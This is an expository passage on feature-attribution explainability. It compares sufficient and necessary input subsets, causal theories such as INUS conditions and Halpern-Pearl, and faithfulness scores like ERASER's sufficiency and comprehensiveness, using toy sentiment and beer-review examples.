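Carter and colleagues found one or two subsets for most beer reviews, and three for a long, enthusiastic review of a barleywine. For each DNA sequence they generally found only one. They counted only disjoint subsets, which share no features, to keep the search manageable and the list readable. There may be many more subsets that overlap.

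The procedure can also miss a disjoint subset. In a five-slot version of the toy model, the review "excellent superb dull dull dull" has a total of −1 + 6 − 3 = 2. The search returns either "excellent" or "superb", depending on how the tie is broken. It then stops, because the other positive word and the three "dull"s total −1 + 3 − 3 = −1, which no longer supports the decision. It therefore reports only one of two words that the model treats identically. The stopping rule would guarantee that no sufficient subset remains only if sufficiency were monotone.

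Zeller's browser example has the same structure. The page that crashed the browser contained several drop-down menus, and delta debugging returned one of them, although one can run it again on the rest. Zeller also looked for settings that would stop a compiler from crashing on a program. All 31 optimisation settings together prevented the crash. The first search found one setting that prevented it on its own, a second search without that setting found another, and the remaining 29 together did not help. Either setting is enough for a programmer who needs a workaround, but anyone who wants to understand the crash would want to know about both.

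*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) argues that even a trivial model can have more than one correct explanation in terms of its features, so incomplete searches are not the only problem. One example is the model described earlier, with separate rules for "very good", "nice" and "good". For the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the minimal sufficient subset is "very good". However, the Shapley value of "nice" (0.367) is well above that of "very" (0.116), because the model would use "nice" if "good" were missing.

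Another of their models rates only the taste of a beer. The review "Tastes good, refreshing" has two minimal subsets, "Tastes good" and "Tastes refreshing". Carter and colleagues' method would return only one of them, because both include "Tastes" and the method does not use a word twice.

However, more subsets are not always better, because masking can create links that were absent from the full input. The same model links each sentiment word to the nearest aspect of the beer. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the second "amazing" is about the smell and has no influence on the taste rating. If the first "amazing" and "smell" are masked, "Tastes" becomes the nearest aspect to the second "amazing", so the model counts that word towards taste. "Tastes" and the second "amazing" therefore form a minimal sufficient subset, although the model did not use the second "amazing" for the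 taste rating in the full review.

Sometimes neither a minimal subset nor Shapley values explain a decision adequately. A third model adds up the sentiment about appearance, smell and taste. In "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", the good smell (+0.6) and the bad taste (−0.6) cancel out, which leaves the +1 for appearance. The minimal subset is "amazing appearance", which doesn't show that the model also used smell and taste. Shapley values do include them, but give "smell" 0.15 and "taste" 0.03, which suggests that smell matters far more, although the model is designed to treat the aspects equally. Camburu and colleagues suggest showing both types of explanation, since a user could then work out the cancellation. That seems realistic for three short phrases, but harder for a 200-word review.

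### Which subset to report

A single subset is the easiest to read, and it is enough for someone who only wants to know one sufficient set of features. But the choice of subset can be arbitrary. In Subercaseaux and colleagues' model with 1,000 features, every minimal robust subset consists of the first feature and any 250 of the other 999, so there are more than 10^240 such subsets. Each includes 250 features that are no different from the 749 it omits.

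Reporting every minimal subset would remove the arbitrariness, but the list would be too long to read. One could instead report every feature that belongs to at least one minimal subset. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) calls this property relevancy and shows that deciding whether a feature has it is in Σ₂ᵖ for a neural network, and no fast method is known. In the 1,000-feature model, this approach would report all 1,000 features.

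A collection of disjoint subsets is a reasonable compromise. Masking the whole collection takes the score below τ, which shows that the model can't reach the decision from the remaining features taken together. It doesn't show that every subset in the collection contributed to the original decision, so Carter and colleagues go too far in saying that the decision can be "unequivocally attributed" to the collection. In the OR-like model, for example, the collection would include the backup phrase even though the score came from the other phrase. Still, unlike a single subset, the collection shows readers that the model can reach the decision in more than one way. It would help to add that the search was not exhaustive and that other sufficient subsets may overlap with these.

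The features common to all sufficient subsets are much easier to find under robust sufficiency. A feature must be in every sufficient subset if changing it alone, with all the others fixed, can change the decision. In the 1,000-feature model, only the first feature passes this test, and it is the one a user would most want to know about. But it doesn't guarantee the decision by itself, and in an overdetermined case, such as the toy review with masks, there may be no common features.

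## How necessity differs from sufficiency

A test of sufficiency keeps "excellent" and masks the rest of the review. A test of necessity changes "excellent" and keeps the rest, and the word is necessary if the decision changes. The two tests measure different things, and on the toy review they give opposite answers.

### Removing a feature or replacing it

Let T be the part of the input under test, which may be one feature or a set of them, and let R be everything outside T. T is necessary by removal if masking it changes the decision:

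d(x_R; b) ≠ d(x).

T is necessary by replacement if at least one of the allowed alternatives changes the decision:

d(x_R; v) ≠ d(x) for some v in V.

These definitions negate the earlier definitions of sufficiency and apply them to the other part of the input, so T is necessary exactly when R is not sufficient. Testing whether "excellent" is necessary means testing whether the other words are sufficient without it. This report uses "contrastive subset" for a set that is necessary by replacement. Others call it a contrastive explanation, and Bassan, Huang and Katz call it a contrastive reason. Their probabilistic version requires the decision to change with probability at least δ when T varies at random. The comprehensiveness score, common in language research, is a graded form of necessity by removal.

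In the toy model, masking "excellent" leaves a total of 1, which gives a probability of 0.731, so the review stays positive. The same holds for masking "superb". Each praise word is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Masking both gives a total of −2 and a probability of 0.119, so the pair is necessary even though neither word is necessary alone. But if "excellent" is replaced with the worst possible word instead of being masked, the total falls to −3 and the decision flips, so "excellent" is necessary under that test.

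| Words changed | Masked | Worst possible words instead | Random replacements that flip the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | z = 5, positive | z = 1, positive | 0 of 3 |
| "excellent" | z = 1, positive | z = −3, negative | 1 of 3 |
| "excellent", "dull" | z = 2, positive | z = −6, negative | 3 of 9 |
| "excellent", "superb" | z = −2, negative | z = −10, negative | 6 of 9 |
| all three | z = −1, negative | z = −13, negative | 17 of 27 |

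Both verdicts on "excellent" are correct. Masking the word shows that the model can reach the same decision without it, and replacing it shows that a different word in that position could have changed the decision. But a word can easily pass the replacement test for necessity. If the worst word subtracted 5 instead of 4, replacing "dull" would also flip the decision, so "dull" would count as just as necessary as "excellent", even though it lowers the review's score.

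Masking can also make a relevant feature look irrelevant. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with three features that outputs "true" only when x₁ − x₂ is greater than 1. On the input (1, 1, 1) it outputs "false", and setting any of the features to zero doesn't change that. Judged by removal, x₁ looks as irrelevant as x₃, which the model doesn't use, even though a large enough x₁ would change the output.

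### Four combinations

Most of the cases come from Camburu and colleagues' model, which rates only the taste of a beer. For the input "Tastes good, refreshing", the minimal sufficient subsets are "Tastes good" and "Tastes refreshing".

| Combination | Example | If only this part is left | If only this part is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient only | "excellent" in "excellent superb dull" | same decision | same decision |
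| Necessary only | "Tastes" in "Tastes good, refreshing" | rating changes | rating changes |
| Both | "Tastes" and "good" together | same rating | rating changes |
| Neither | "good" in "Tastes good, refreshing" | rating changes | same rating |

The last row is the easiest to misread, because a word that fails both tests can still be relevant. "Good" fails both but supports the taste rating, and "dull" in the toy review fails both but counts against the positive decision. The row above can also be misread, since "Tastes" and "good" are necessary as a pair only because "Tastes" is necessary by itself. A necessary set can include extra words, just as a sufficient one can, so it must also be required to be minimal.

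The necessity and sufficiency tests sometimes pick out the same words. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, trained a network on film reviews and studied sentences of ten words or fewer. The network wrongly classified "read book forget movie" as positive. They used "plate" as the replacement word because the usual token for an unknown word itself received a positive prediction. "Read", "forget" and "movie" together were enough for the positive prediction, and changing any one of them to "plate" made it negative. This is the AND-like case, in which the prediction depends on every part.

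### Overdetermination

The OR-like case is harder because neither "excellent" nor "superb" is necessary by removal, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither contributed to the positive decision. The standard legal test of causation, the but-for test, has the same problem. It holds that one event caused another if the second would not have occurred without the first. Necessity by removal applies this test to a model's input, so it fails in the same kind of case. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) calls a case overdetermined when a theory of causation recognises a cause that fails the but-for test.

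Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, starts from a simpler case. Experts decide that a short circuit caused a house fire. They don't think it was necessary, because an overturned oil stove could have started a fire too. Nor do they think it was sufficient, because there had to be something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. What they mean is that the short circuit was an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that was itself unnecessary but sufficient. The initials give the name, INUS condition. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and Y,

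(A and X) or Y

is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient by itself.

In the beer review, "good" failed both simple tests but fits this definition, with "good" as A, "Tastes" as X, and "Tastes refreshing" as Y. Every feature in a minimal robustly sufficient subset is at least an INUS condition, meaning that it is an INUS condition or is sufficient or necessary by itself.

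For Mackie, however, being an INUS condition is not enough to be the cause. "A caused P" usually also implies that A was present, that X was present, and that every sufficient condition not containing A was absent. A sufficient subset guarantees the first two but not the third. The toy review contains both "excellent" and "superb", so neither qualifies as the cause. This is a good reason to look for other sufficient subsets after finding one, since a subset that doesn't contain A would undermine the claim that A was the cause.

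In Mackie's examples of overdetermination, lightning and a tramp's cigarette set a barn alight at the same spot and moment, and two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart simultaneously. Each proposed cause is redundant given the other, and only "one or the other" is necessary. Mackie thinks we hesitate to call either bullet the cause of death, and that our ordinary concept of a cause leaves us free to decide. We don't hesitate when a factor belongs to every sufficient condition present. Suppose an injured wicket-keeper in a cricket match can't bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Losing his batting or dropping the catch would each have been enough to lose the match, but the injury was part of both sufficient conditions, so it caused the defeat. In the beer review, "tastes" likewise belongs to every sufficient condition.

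Later theories try to settle the cases that Mackie left open. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) compares three versions of a definition that applies the but-for test under altered circumstances. Suppose that lightning and an arsonist's match would each have burned down a forest. The two older versions allow us to imagine that nobody dropped the match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. The match is a cause by the same reasoning. The newest version lets us hold other facts only at their actual values, so the lightning and the match are jointly the cause, and each is part of it.

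In the toy review with masks, each praise word is a cause under the older versions of the definition, while the pair is a cause under Halpern's newest version. When a description contains only the features and the decision, the causes under the newest version are exactly the minimal contrastive subsets, because the features don't influence one another and holding some of them at their actual values changes nothing.

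Considering imagined circumstances can make too many things count as causes. In Halpern's example, candidate A wins a vote by 17 to 2. If a third candidate is added who receives no votes, the older versions of the definition count the two people who voted against A as causes of A's victory, because their votes would matter under some rearrangement of the other votes. The toy model has the same problem. With "superb" masked, replacing "dull" by the worst word takes the total from 1 to −2, so "dull" would count as a cause of "positive". The newest version avoids this, which seems a clear advantage for explaining a classifier.

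A related problem is preemption, in which one sufficient factor produces the outcome before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it a moment before Billy's would have. Most people call Suzy's throw the cause, but a description that contains only the two throws and the broken bottle doesn't distinguish her throw from Billy's, so Halpern has to add facts about whose rock hit. The OR-like model from the beer reviews has the same structure, since "creme brulee" produced the score and "smells amazing" would have been sufficient without it. A test that records only the final decision can't show which phrase determined it, so one has to look at the scores or inside the model.

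### How the two kinds of subset determine each other

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* proves that if V contains every possible input, the minimal sufficient subsets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive subsets, and vice versa. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one element of each, and it is minimal if removing any of its elements would make it no longer a hitting set. The proof builds on work on diagnosing faults that the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published in the 1980s.

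A set of features S is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. If S had no feature in common with some contrastive set T, changing T could flip the decision while every feature of S stayed fixed, so S would not be sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some change to the features outside S flips the decision, so those features contain a contrastive set that shares no feature with S.

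In the toy review, the only minimal robustly sufficient subset is {"excellent", "superb"}. The minimal contrastive subsets are {"excellent"} and {"superb"}, since replacing either word can flip the decision and replacing "dull" cannot. Any set that shares a word with each contrastive subset must contain both words, so the minimal such set is the sufficient subset. Likewise, the minimal sets that share a word with the sufficient subset are the two contrastive subsets.

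The same relation holds for the beer review when words are removed instead of replaced. The minimal sets that hit both {"Tastes", "good"} and {"Tastes", "refreshing"} are {"Tastes"} and {"good", "refreshing"}. These are also the only minimal removals that change the rating.

One consequence is the rule used earlier, that a feature is in every sufficient subset exactly when it forms a contrastive subset by itself. Another, from *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, is that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient subset exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive one. A report of all the minimal subsets of either kind therefore includes the same features, grouped differently, but if the report gives only one subset, the choice of kind can greatly change which features appear.

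Contrastive subsets are often easier to find than sufficient ones. Bassan, Huang and Katz cite results by Barceló and colleagues that finding the smallest contrastive subset takes polynomial time for a decision tree and is NP-hard for a neural network, in both cases a lower complexity class than finding the smallest sufficient subset. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) uses this difference, since computing the contrastive subsets and then their smallest hitting set often takes less work than searching for the smallest sufficient subset directly. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) gives an initial result of this kind for probabilistic sufficiency.

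*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* enumerated every minimal sufficient subset and every minimal contrastive subset for six datasets. The models were ensembles of small decision trees, for which this is feasible. In the German credit data, an applicant had on average 59 minimal sufficient subsets and 67 minimal contrastive ones. The contrastive subsets were smaller, averaging 1.4 to 3.6 features depending on the dataset, and many had just one.

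In another experiment, a tree ensemble learned to tell real images of handwritten digits from fakes generated by a neural network. For a real 6, many of the pixels that could each flip the decision alone lay at the edge of the image, far from the digit. The generator sometimes left grey pixels there, which real images rarely contain, and the classifier had learned to detect this defect. By the duality, a robustly sufficient subset for "real" has to include every pixel that can flip the decision alone. It would therefore contain these edge pixels mixed with many others, whereas the one-pixel contrastive subsets isolate them.

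The duality depends on monotonicity, so it can fail when a fixed mask replaces missing features. With the toy model's threshold again at 0.85, "excellent" suffices alone but not together with "dull". Masking "superb" leaves only those two words, so "superb" is necessary even though "excellent" is sufficient without it.

Watson and colleagues found the same pattern in their trained network, although they don't discuss it in these terms. The network classified the sentence "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. When the other six words were replaced with the unknown-word token, "choose" alone was enough for a negative prediction, and so was "even". Yet changing any one of "better", "choose", "paul" or "even" in the full sentence made the prediction positive. For this sentence, it is true both that "choose" suffices and that "even" is indispensable, and a reader told only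 one of these facts would misunderstand the decision.

### Measuring both at once

Since either test can mislead, several researchers have tried to combine them. Watson and colleagues turn each into a degree. They choose a distribution of inputs z, called the context, and a factor c, a condition that each input either meets (c(z) = 1) or doesn't. For an outcome y,

probability of sufficiency = P(f(z) = y | c(z) = 1),

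probability of necessity = P(c(z) = 1 | f(z) = y),

where f(z) is the model's decision. They compare these to precision and recall: of the inputs that meet the condition, how many have the outcome, and of the inputs with the outcome, how many meet the condition.

If the context is the toy model's 27 random fillings, 10 of which are positive, praise in the first slot has a probability of sufficiency of 6/9, as before. Its probability of necessity is 6/10, because 6 of the 10 positive fillings have praise in that slot.

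LENS, an algorithm by Watson and colleagues, finds the minimal factors whose sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold, then reports how much of the outcome those factors cover together. If the candidates are praise in particular slots, praise in any single slot meets a threshold of 0.6, and together these factors cover all 10 positive combinations. A threshold of 0.7 requires praise in two slots, which guarantees a positive decision but covers only 7 of the 10. Watson and colleagues note that, in general, demanding more sufficiency lowers the cumulative necessity.

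Watson and colleagues required a sufficiency of 0.9 in their tests on the German credit data. Anchors, an older method that looks for a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction, missed this target for 14 of 100 inputs, while LENS met it for all of them. But LENS checks every subset, so the input has to be short. For spam emails, they treated each large piece, such as the sender or the subject line, as a single feature, which gave about ten features in all.

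Unlike the necessity defined at the start of this section, theirs describes how common a factor is among all inputs with the same outcome, and it doesn't involve removing anything from the input being explained. It is therefore informative about the model's general behavior. The removal and replacement tests are more relevant to a question about one particular decision.

Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, stay with removal. Let f_S(x) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their values and the rest vary at random, and let f_∅(x) be its average output when everything varies. With ρ as a measure of distance, such as the absolute difference, they define two errors for a subset S with complement R:

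Δ_suf(S) = ρ(f(x), f_S(x)),

Δ_nec(S) = ρ(f_R(x), f_∅(x)).

A subset is sufficient if keeping it nearly preserves the output, and necessary if removing it leaves the model with nearly its uninformed output. Their unified measure is a weighted average,

Δ_uni(S) = α·Δ_suf(S) + (1 − α)·Δ_nec(S),

with α between 0 and 1. They look for the subset with the lowest value among those up to a given size. The size limit is essential, because the whole input has both errors equal to zero.

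With masks as the only filling, the toy model gives:

| Subset | Δ_suf | Δ_nec | Δ_uni at α = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0.101 | 0.462 | 0.282 |
| "excellent", "superb" | 0.011 | 0.150 | 0.081 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Excellent" seems an adequate explanation by sufficiency alone, but the unified measure shows that it leaves out the effect of "dull". The remaining 0.150 for the pair comes from "dull", which pulls the output below its uninformed level of 0.269. This notion of necessity therefore also counts evidence against the decision.

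Bharti and colleagues prove that a sufficient subset and a necessary subset must overlap if the sufficient one stays sufficient whenever features are added to it and the allowed error is less than half the distance between f(x) and f_∅(x). If the two did not overlap, removing the necessary subset would leave the sufficient one intact. The output would then have to be within the allowed error of both f(x) and f_∅(x), which is impossible because they are too far apart.

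The main experiments use images, and one of the networks tested detects bleeding in brain scans. The sufficient subsets marked one or two haemorrhages in a scan but never all of them, while the necessary subsets covered at least part of every one. In one patient with bleeding in both frontal lobes, the sufficient subset contained only the left side. Several popular weighting methods also found sufficient regions in a set of 20 scans, but none found necessary regions.

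These results are good evidence that a sufficient subset can omit parts of the input that affect the model's output. They don't show that removing a necessary subset would change the model's decision. The model's output for the average image, used as the uninformed level, was about 0.64, so with a cut-off of one half it would still report bleeding after the removal.

In the second image experiment, a network classified celebrities as smiling or not. The sufficient subset was the smile itself. But when Bharti and colleagues removed that region and had a generator fill it in, the generator kept producing smiles, and the network kept detecting them. The necessary subset also included the dimples and the eyes. When all of these were removed, half of the generated faces had no smile. This is less clear evidence about the network, because the generator can infer a smile from the eyes even if the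 network doesn't use them. The same difficulty affects conditional sampling in tests of sufficiency.

They also varied α on data about incomes in California, with ten features per person. When the subset was limited to three features, the best subset changed steadily as α shifted weight from necessity to sufficiency. A user of the measure therefore still has to decide which matters more.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, apply a combined measure to time series such as heart recordings, and a method for source code also demands both properties. Ma and colleagues adapt the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. For a subset S with complement R, and random fillings v, it is

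PNS(S) = P(d(x_S; v) = d(x) and d(x_R; v) ≠ d(x)).

With the toy's random fillings, this is 6/9 × 1/3 = 2/9 for "excellent" and 1 × 6/9 = 6/9 for the pair.

Because PNS takes too much computation to optimise directly, TimePNS first learns a sufficient subset. It then makes changes in a learned model of the underlying process and uses the effects to adjust the selection. In a comparison on one recording from an epilepsy dataset, each method selected half of the data, and every selection was sufficient. Removing the half chosen by an earlier method, TimeX, lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.001, while removing the half chosen by TimePNS lowered it by 0.740. The data that TimeX left out were therefore also sufficient. On one artificial dataset where the correct answer was known, a smaller share of TimePNS's selection was irrelevant (precision of 0.92, against 0.83 for TimeX), but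 it missed more of the relevant data (recall of 0.32 against 0.39).

Ma and colleagues motivate the method with a heart attack that appears on an electrocardiogram as a raised segment in some leads and a lowered segment in others. In their account, either pattern alone preserves the classifier's prediction, but masking the raised segment flips it and masking the lowered one doesn't. Since the lowered segment is still present when the raised one is masked, this can happen only if sufficiency isn't monotone, meaning that adding data to a sufficient subset can make it insufficient. If sufficiency were monotone, masking either segment would leave the prediction unchanged, and neither would be necessary.

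### What would have been enough, and what would have changed the outcome

A sufficient subset shows what would have been enough for the decision, which helps a user check whether the model had acceptable grounds. If one visible haemorrhage suffices for an alarm, a doctor can confirm that the alarm was justified by looking at it. But a doctor planning treatment also needs to know about any other haemorrhages, and a sufficient subset gives no reason to expect them.

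A contrastive subset shows what could have changed the outcome, which people usually want to know after a refusal. A loan applicant gains little from learning that income and savings were enough for the bank to refuse if changing either one would not have helped.

But the names of the features are not enough for this purpose. A user also has to know which replacement flips the decision. In the toy review, "excellent" is contrastive only because replacing it with one extremely negative word does so. Watson and colleagues therefore report replacement values. For a 23-year-old whom a model had denied credit, their list of changes that could reverse the decision included a more highly skilled job and a loan duration of 30 instead of 45. It also included being 65 and owning a home, which may be true of the model but doesn't help the applicant.

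## When a sufficient subset is a faithful explanation

Tests of sufficiency and necessity measure a model's output on altered inputs, but an explanation is supposed to describe what the model did with the original input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

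Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they already understood the model they wouldn't need the explanation. Checking whether an explanation improves people's decisions doesn't test faithfulness either. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would get better at telling when to trust the model, even though every highlight would misstate what the model did. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats usefulness as separate from both faithfulness and plausibility.

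Carter and colleagues studied beer reviews in which human annotators had marked the sentences that expressed an opinion about aroma. When the network received only those sentences, it often no longer reached its original decision. The annotators had chosen sensible evidence for the rating, but the network's decision often depended on other text in the review.

An explanation can also be faithful to the model and wrong about the world. Carter and colleagues studied 422 networks that each predict whether a particular protein binds to a stretch of DNA. The sufficient subsets they found matched the known binding patterns more closely than other methods' selections did, and they argued that networks this accurate must reflect the biological mechanism. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, reject this kind of inference.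 Accuracy shows that the model's predictions match the outcomes, and faithfulness shows that the explanation matches the model, but neither shows that the model works the way the phenomenon does. A match with a known binding pattern is evidence from outside the model, so it does support the biological interpretation, but for a protein without a known pattern, the subset is only a hypothesis to test.

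### What a reader may take a subset to mean

We can judge whether a subset is faithful only once we know what claim about the model it is meant to support. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call the usual requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" partly for this reason. A reader may take highlighted words to be a summary that the model made before deciding, or a justification for a decision it had already made. If "excellent" is highlighted in the toy review "excellent superb dull", a reader could interpret it in at least four ways.

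| Reading of "excellent" | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the same answer on this word alone | mask the rest | true (probability 0.881) |
| The model used this word | inspect the computation | true (it added 3) |
| The model used nothing else | inspect the computation | false ("superb" added 3, "dull" took away 1) |
| The model needed this word | mask it | false (probability 0.731 without it) |

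Carter and colleagues call their method "entirely faithful to any type of model". This is true by construction under the first reading, because the search runs the actual model rather than a simplified copy and returns only subsets whose score reaches the threshold. Anyone can check the result by repeating the run.

They also write that their explanations point to the relevant information the model "uses to arrive at a decision", which is the second reading. The method guarantees only part of this. Each returned subset is 1-minimal, so every feature in it matters on the masked input, but it may not have mattered on the original. In the beer model described earlier, masking the word "smell" made the second "amazing" count towards taste, which it had not done in the full review. The method does not guarantee the third or fourth reading at all, and both are false in the toy review.

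### From "enough" to "relied on"

The step from sufficiency to faithfulness rests on an argument that researchers seldom write out in full:

1. The model gives the same answer on the subset alone.
2. Its answer on the subset comes about in the same way as its answer on the full input.
3. No other part of the input was doing the work.

Therefore, the model relied on the subset.

The first premise is the easiest to check, but whether it holds depends on the stated filler and decision rule. For example, with a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.5, "excellent" is not sufficient even when masks fill the other slots.

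The second premise is false if shortening the input changes how the model arrives at its answer. Suppose a sentiment model has learned to call every review of fewer than five words positive, because the short reviews in its training data were mostly enthusiastic. Almost any single word from a long positive review, even "the", would then be sufficient, though the model's rule for short reviews did not affect the original prediction. Similarly, some of Zeller's shortened inputs crashed a program in a different place than the original input did. Finding out how often trained networks behave like this requires experiments on incomplete inputs.

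In the toy model the second premise is true, because "excellent" adds 3 whatever is in the other slots. A second model could store the toy model's probabilities for every possible review, including those with masks, in a table and look them up. No word adds anything to a total in this model, and the probabilities for "excellent" alone and for the full review come from unrelated entries. Because the two models give identical outputs on every input, a search for sufficient subsets returns the same explanations for both. No test that only records outputs can therefore establish the second premise.

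Some researchers would reply that the difference doesn't matter. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many evaluations assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, the lookup table and the toy model share a reasoning process. This is a defensible use of "reasoning" for someone who cares only about behaviour. But "the model relied on these words" then describes only how the model's outputs vary with its inputs, and readers are likely to think it means more.

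The third premise fails in overdetermined cases, such as the toy review, where "superb" contributed as much as "excellent". The first two premises still support a weaker conclusion, that the subset was part of what the model relied on, as "excellent" was. This conclusion would be false for "smells amazing" in the OR-like model, where "creme brulee" set the score, but the second premise is also false there, because the model relies on "creme brulee" in the full review and on "smells amazing" in the subset.

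A test of necessity supports the third premise but doesn't prove it. If the decision changes when the subset is masked, the rest of the input could not have produced it alone, but may still have contributed to it. If "dull" in the toy review is replaced with a mildly positive word that adds 0.5, "excellent" and "superb" together are sufficient (z = 5) and necessary by removal (z = −0.5 without them), but the third word also raises the total.

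The conclusion can also fail when the decision is the model's default. If the model outputs "positive" even when every word is masked, perhaps no word influenced the decision.

### The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores

An explanation simplifies the model by design, so there is nearly always an input on which it doesn't match the model's behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider strict faithfulness an unrealistic goal and call for measuring how faithful an explanation is. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some inputs but not others.

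DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven language datasets with human-marked evidence, proposed the two scores that language researchers now commonly use. Let f be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full input x, and keep that class fixed throughout. For a subset S with the rest of the input R,

sufficiency score = f(x) − f(S alone),

comprehensiveness score = f(x) − f(R alone).

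A low sufficiency score means that the subset nearly preserves the model's confidence, and a high comprehensiveness score means that removing the subset reduces it. DeYoung and colleagues delete the missing words. With masks instead, the toy review gives:

| Subset | f(S alone) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | f(R alone) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.119 | 0.863 | 0.993 | −0.011 |
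| "excellent" | 0.881 | 0.101 | 0.731 | 0.251 |
| "excellent", "superb" | 0.993 | −0.011 | 0.119 | 0.863 |
| all three | 0.982 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.713 |

The problem with "excellent" shows in its comprehensiveness score, because the model remains fairly confident without the word. Adding "superb" improves both scores. But the pair also scores better than the complete review on both measures, because it leaves out the one word that counted against the decision. Someone who picks the explanation with the best scores will therefore omit "dull", although the model used it. DeYoung and colleagues note that a negative comprehensiveness score, such as that of "dull", would be odd if the subset were the reason for the prediction. A negative sufficiency score also deserves attention, because it means the model is more confident on the subset than on the full input.

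The sufficiency score measures how nearly the first premise of the argument above holds, and the comprehensiveness score is evidence about the third. Neither bears directly on the second. Both scores come from running the model on incomplete inputs, so any problem with its answers on those inputs affects the scores too. DeYoung and colleagues themselves describe how to measure faithfulness as an open question.

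The scores can still roughly separate faithfulness from plausibility. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by several methods, kept or deleted the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%, and averaged the results. Ranking by attention, the relevance weights inside the network, agreed best with the words that people had marked. It scored 0.417 on a scale up to 1, against 0.280 for LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered inputs. LIME had the better comprehensiveness score, 0.187 against 0.129, and a negligible lead in sufficiency, where lower is better, 0.093 against 0.097. A random ranking scored 0.058 and 0.330, so both methods found words that mattered to the output. The differences between the two methods are modest and come from one dataset, but attention would have ranked above LIME if they had been judged by human agreement alone.

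Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, found a similar divergence in the large language model Qwen2.5-7B. They asked it to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and to quote the words that supported its answer. For Hindi sentences, they requested the explanation in either Hindi or English, with the quotations in Hindi both times. When the explanation was to be in English rather than Hindi, masking the quoted words changed the answer less often (46% of cases, compared with 72%), but keeping only those words preserved it more often (39%, compared with 25%). For Bengali, the quotations also came closer to the words that people had marked.

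Banerjee and colleagues interpret the combination of higher sufficiency and lower necessity as a sign of justification after the fact. But one would also expect this combination if the model had quoted only one of several adequate pieces of evidence, leaving the others in the text. With three possible answers, a model that answered at random on the masked text would preserve its original answer about a third of the time, so the quoted words were hardly sufficient under either condition, at 25% and 39%.

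### Why the scores can disagree

In the toy model, the two scores always rank subsets in the same order. The words' contributions add up to a fixed total, so the more of it a subset keeps, the less remains when that subset is removed. When features interact, the two rankings may differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers use several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three of these measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

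Their third measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that give every feature a weight. It is the average squared difference between the change in score that the weights predict when the input is altered and the actual change. Lower values are better.

Their example has four features, each switched on, and a model whose score is 20. Switching off feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. The model gives a score of 1 if only features 1 and 2 are on, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. Three explanations assign different weights to the features, and the two features with the largest weights form the subset:

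| Weights of features 1–4 | Subset | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure ranks a different explanation best (in bold). For the first row, the sufficiency score is 20 − 1 = 19, and the comprehensiveness score is 20 − 6 = 14, because features 3 and 4 remain. The weights in that row exactly match the effect of switching off each feature by itself, so their infidelity is zero. But feature 1's large effect depends on other features being on. Switching it off lowers the model's score by 12, while features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1. Switching on a feature never lowers the score in this model, so the measures don't disagree because of evidence against the decision.

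The example proves that the rankings can conflict, but it doesn't estimate how often they do. If we divide the scores by 20 to turn them into probabilities, as Shanklin and colleagues suggest, the three subsets reach only 0.05, 0.35 and 0.30. None would preserve a decision with a threshold of 0.5, so a user who first required sufficiency for the decision would reject all three.

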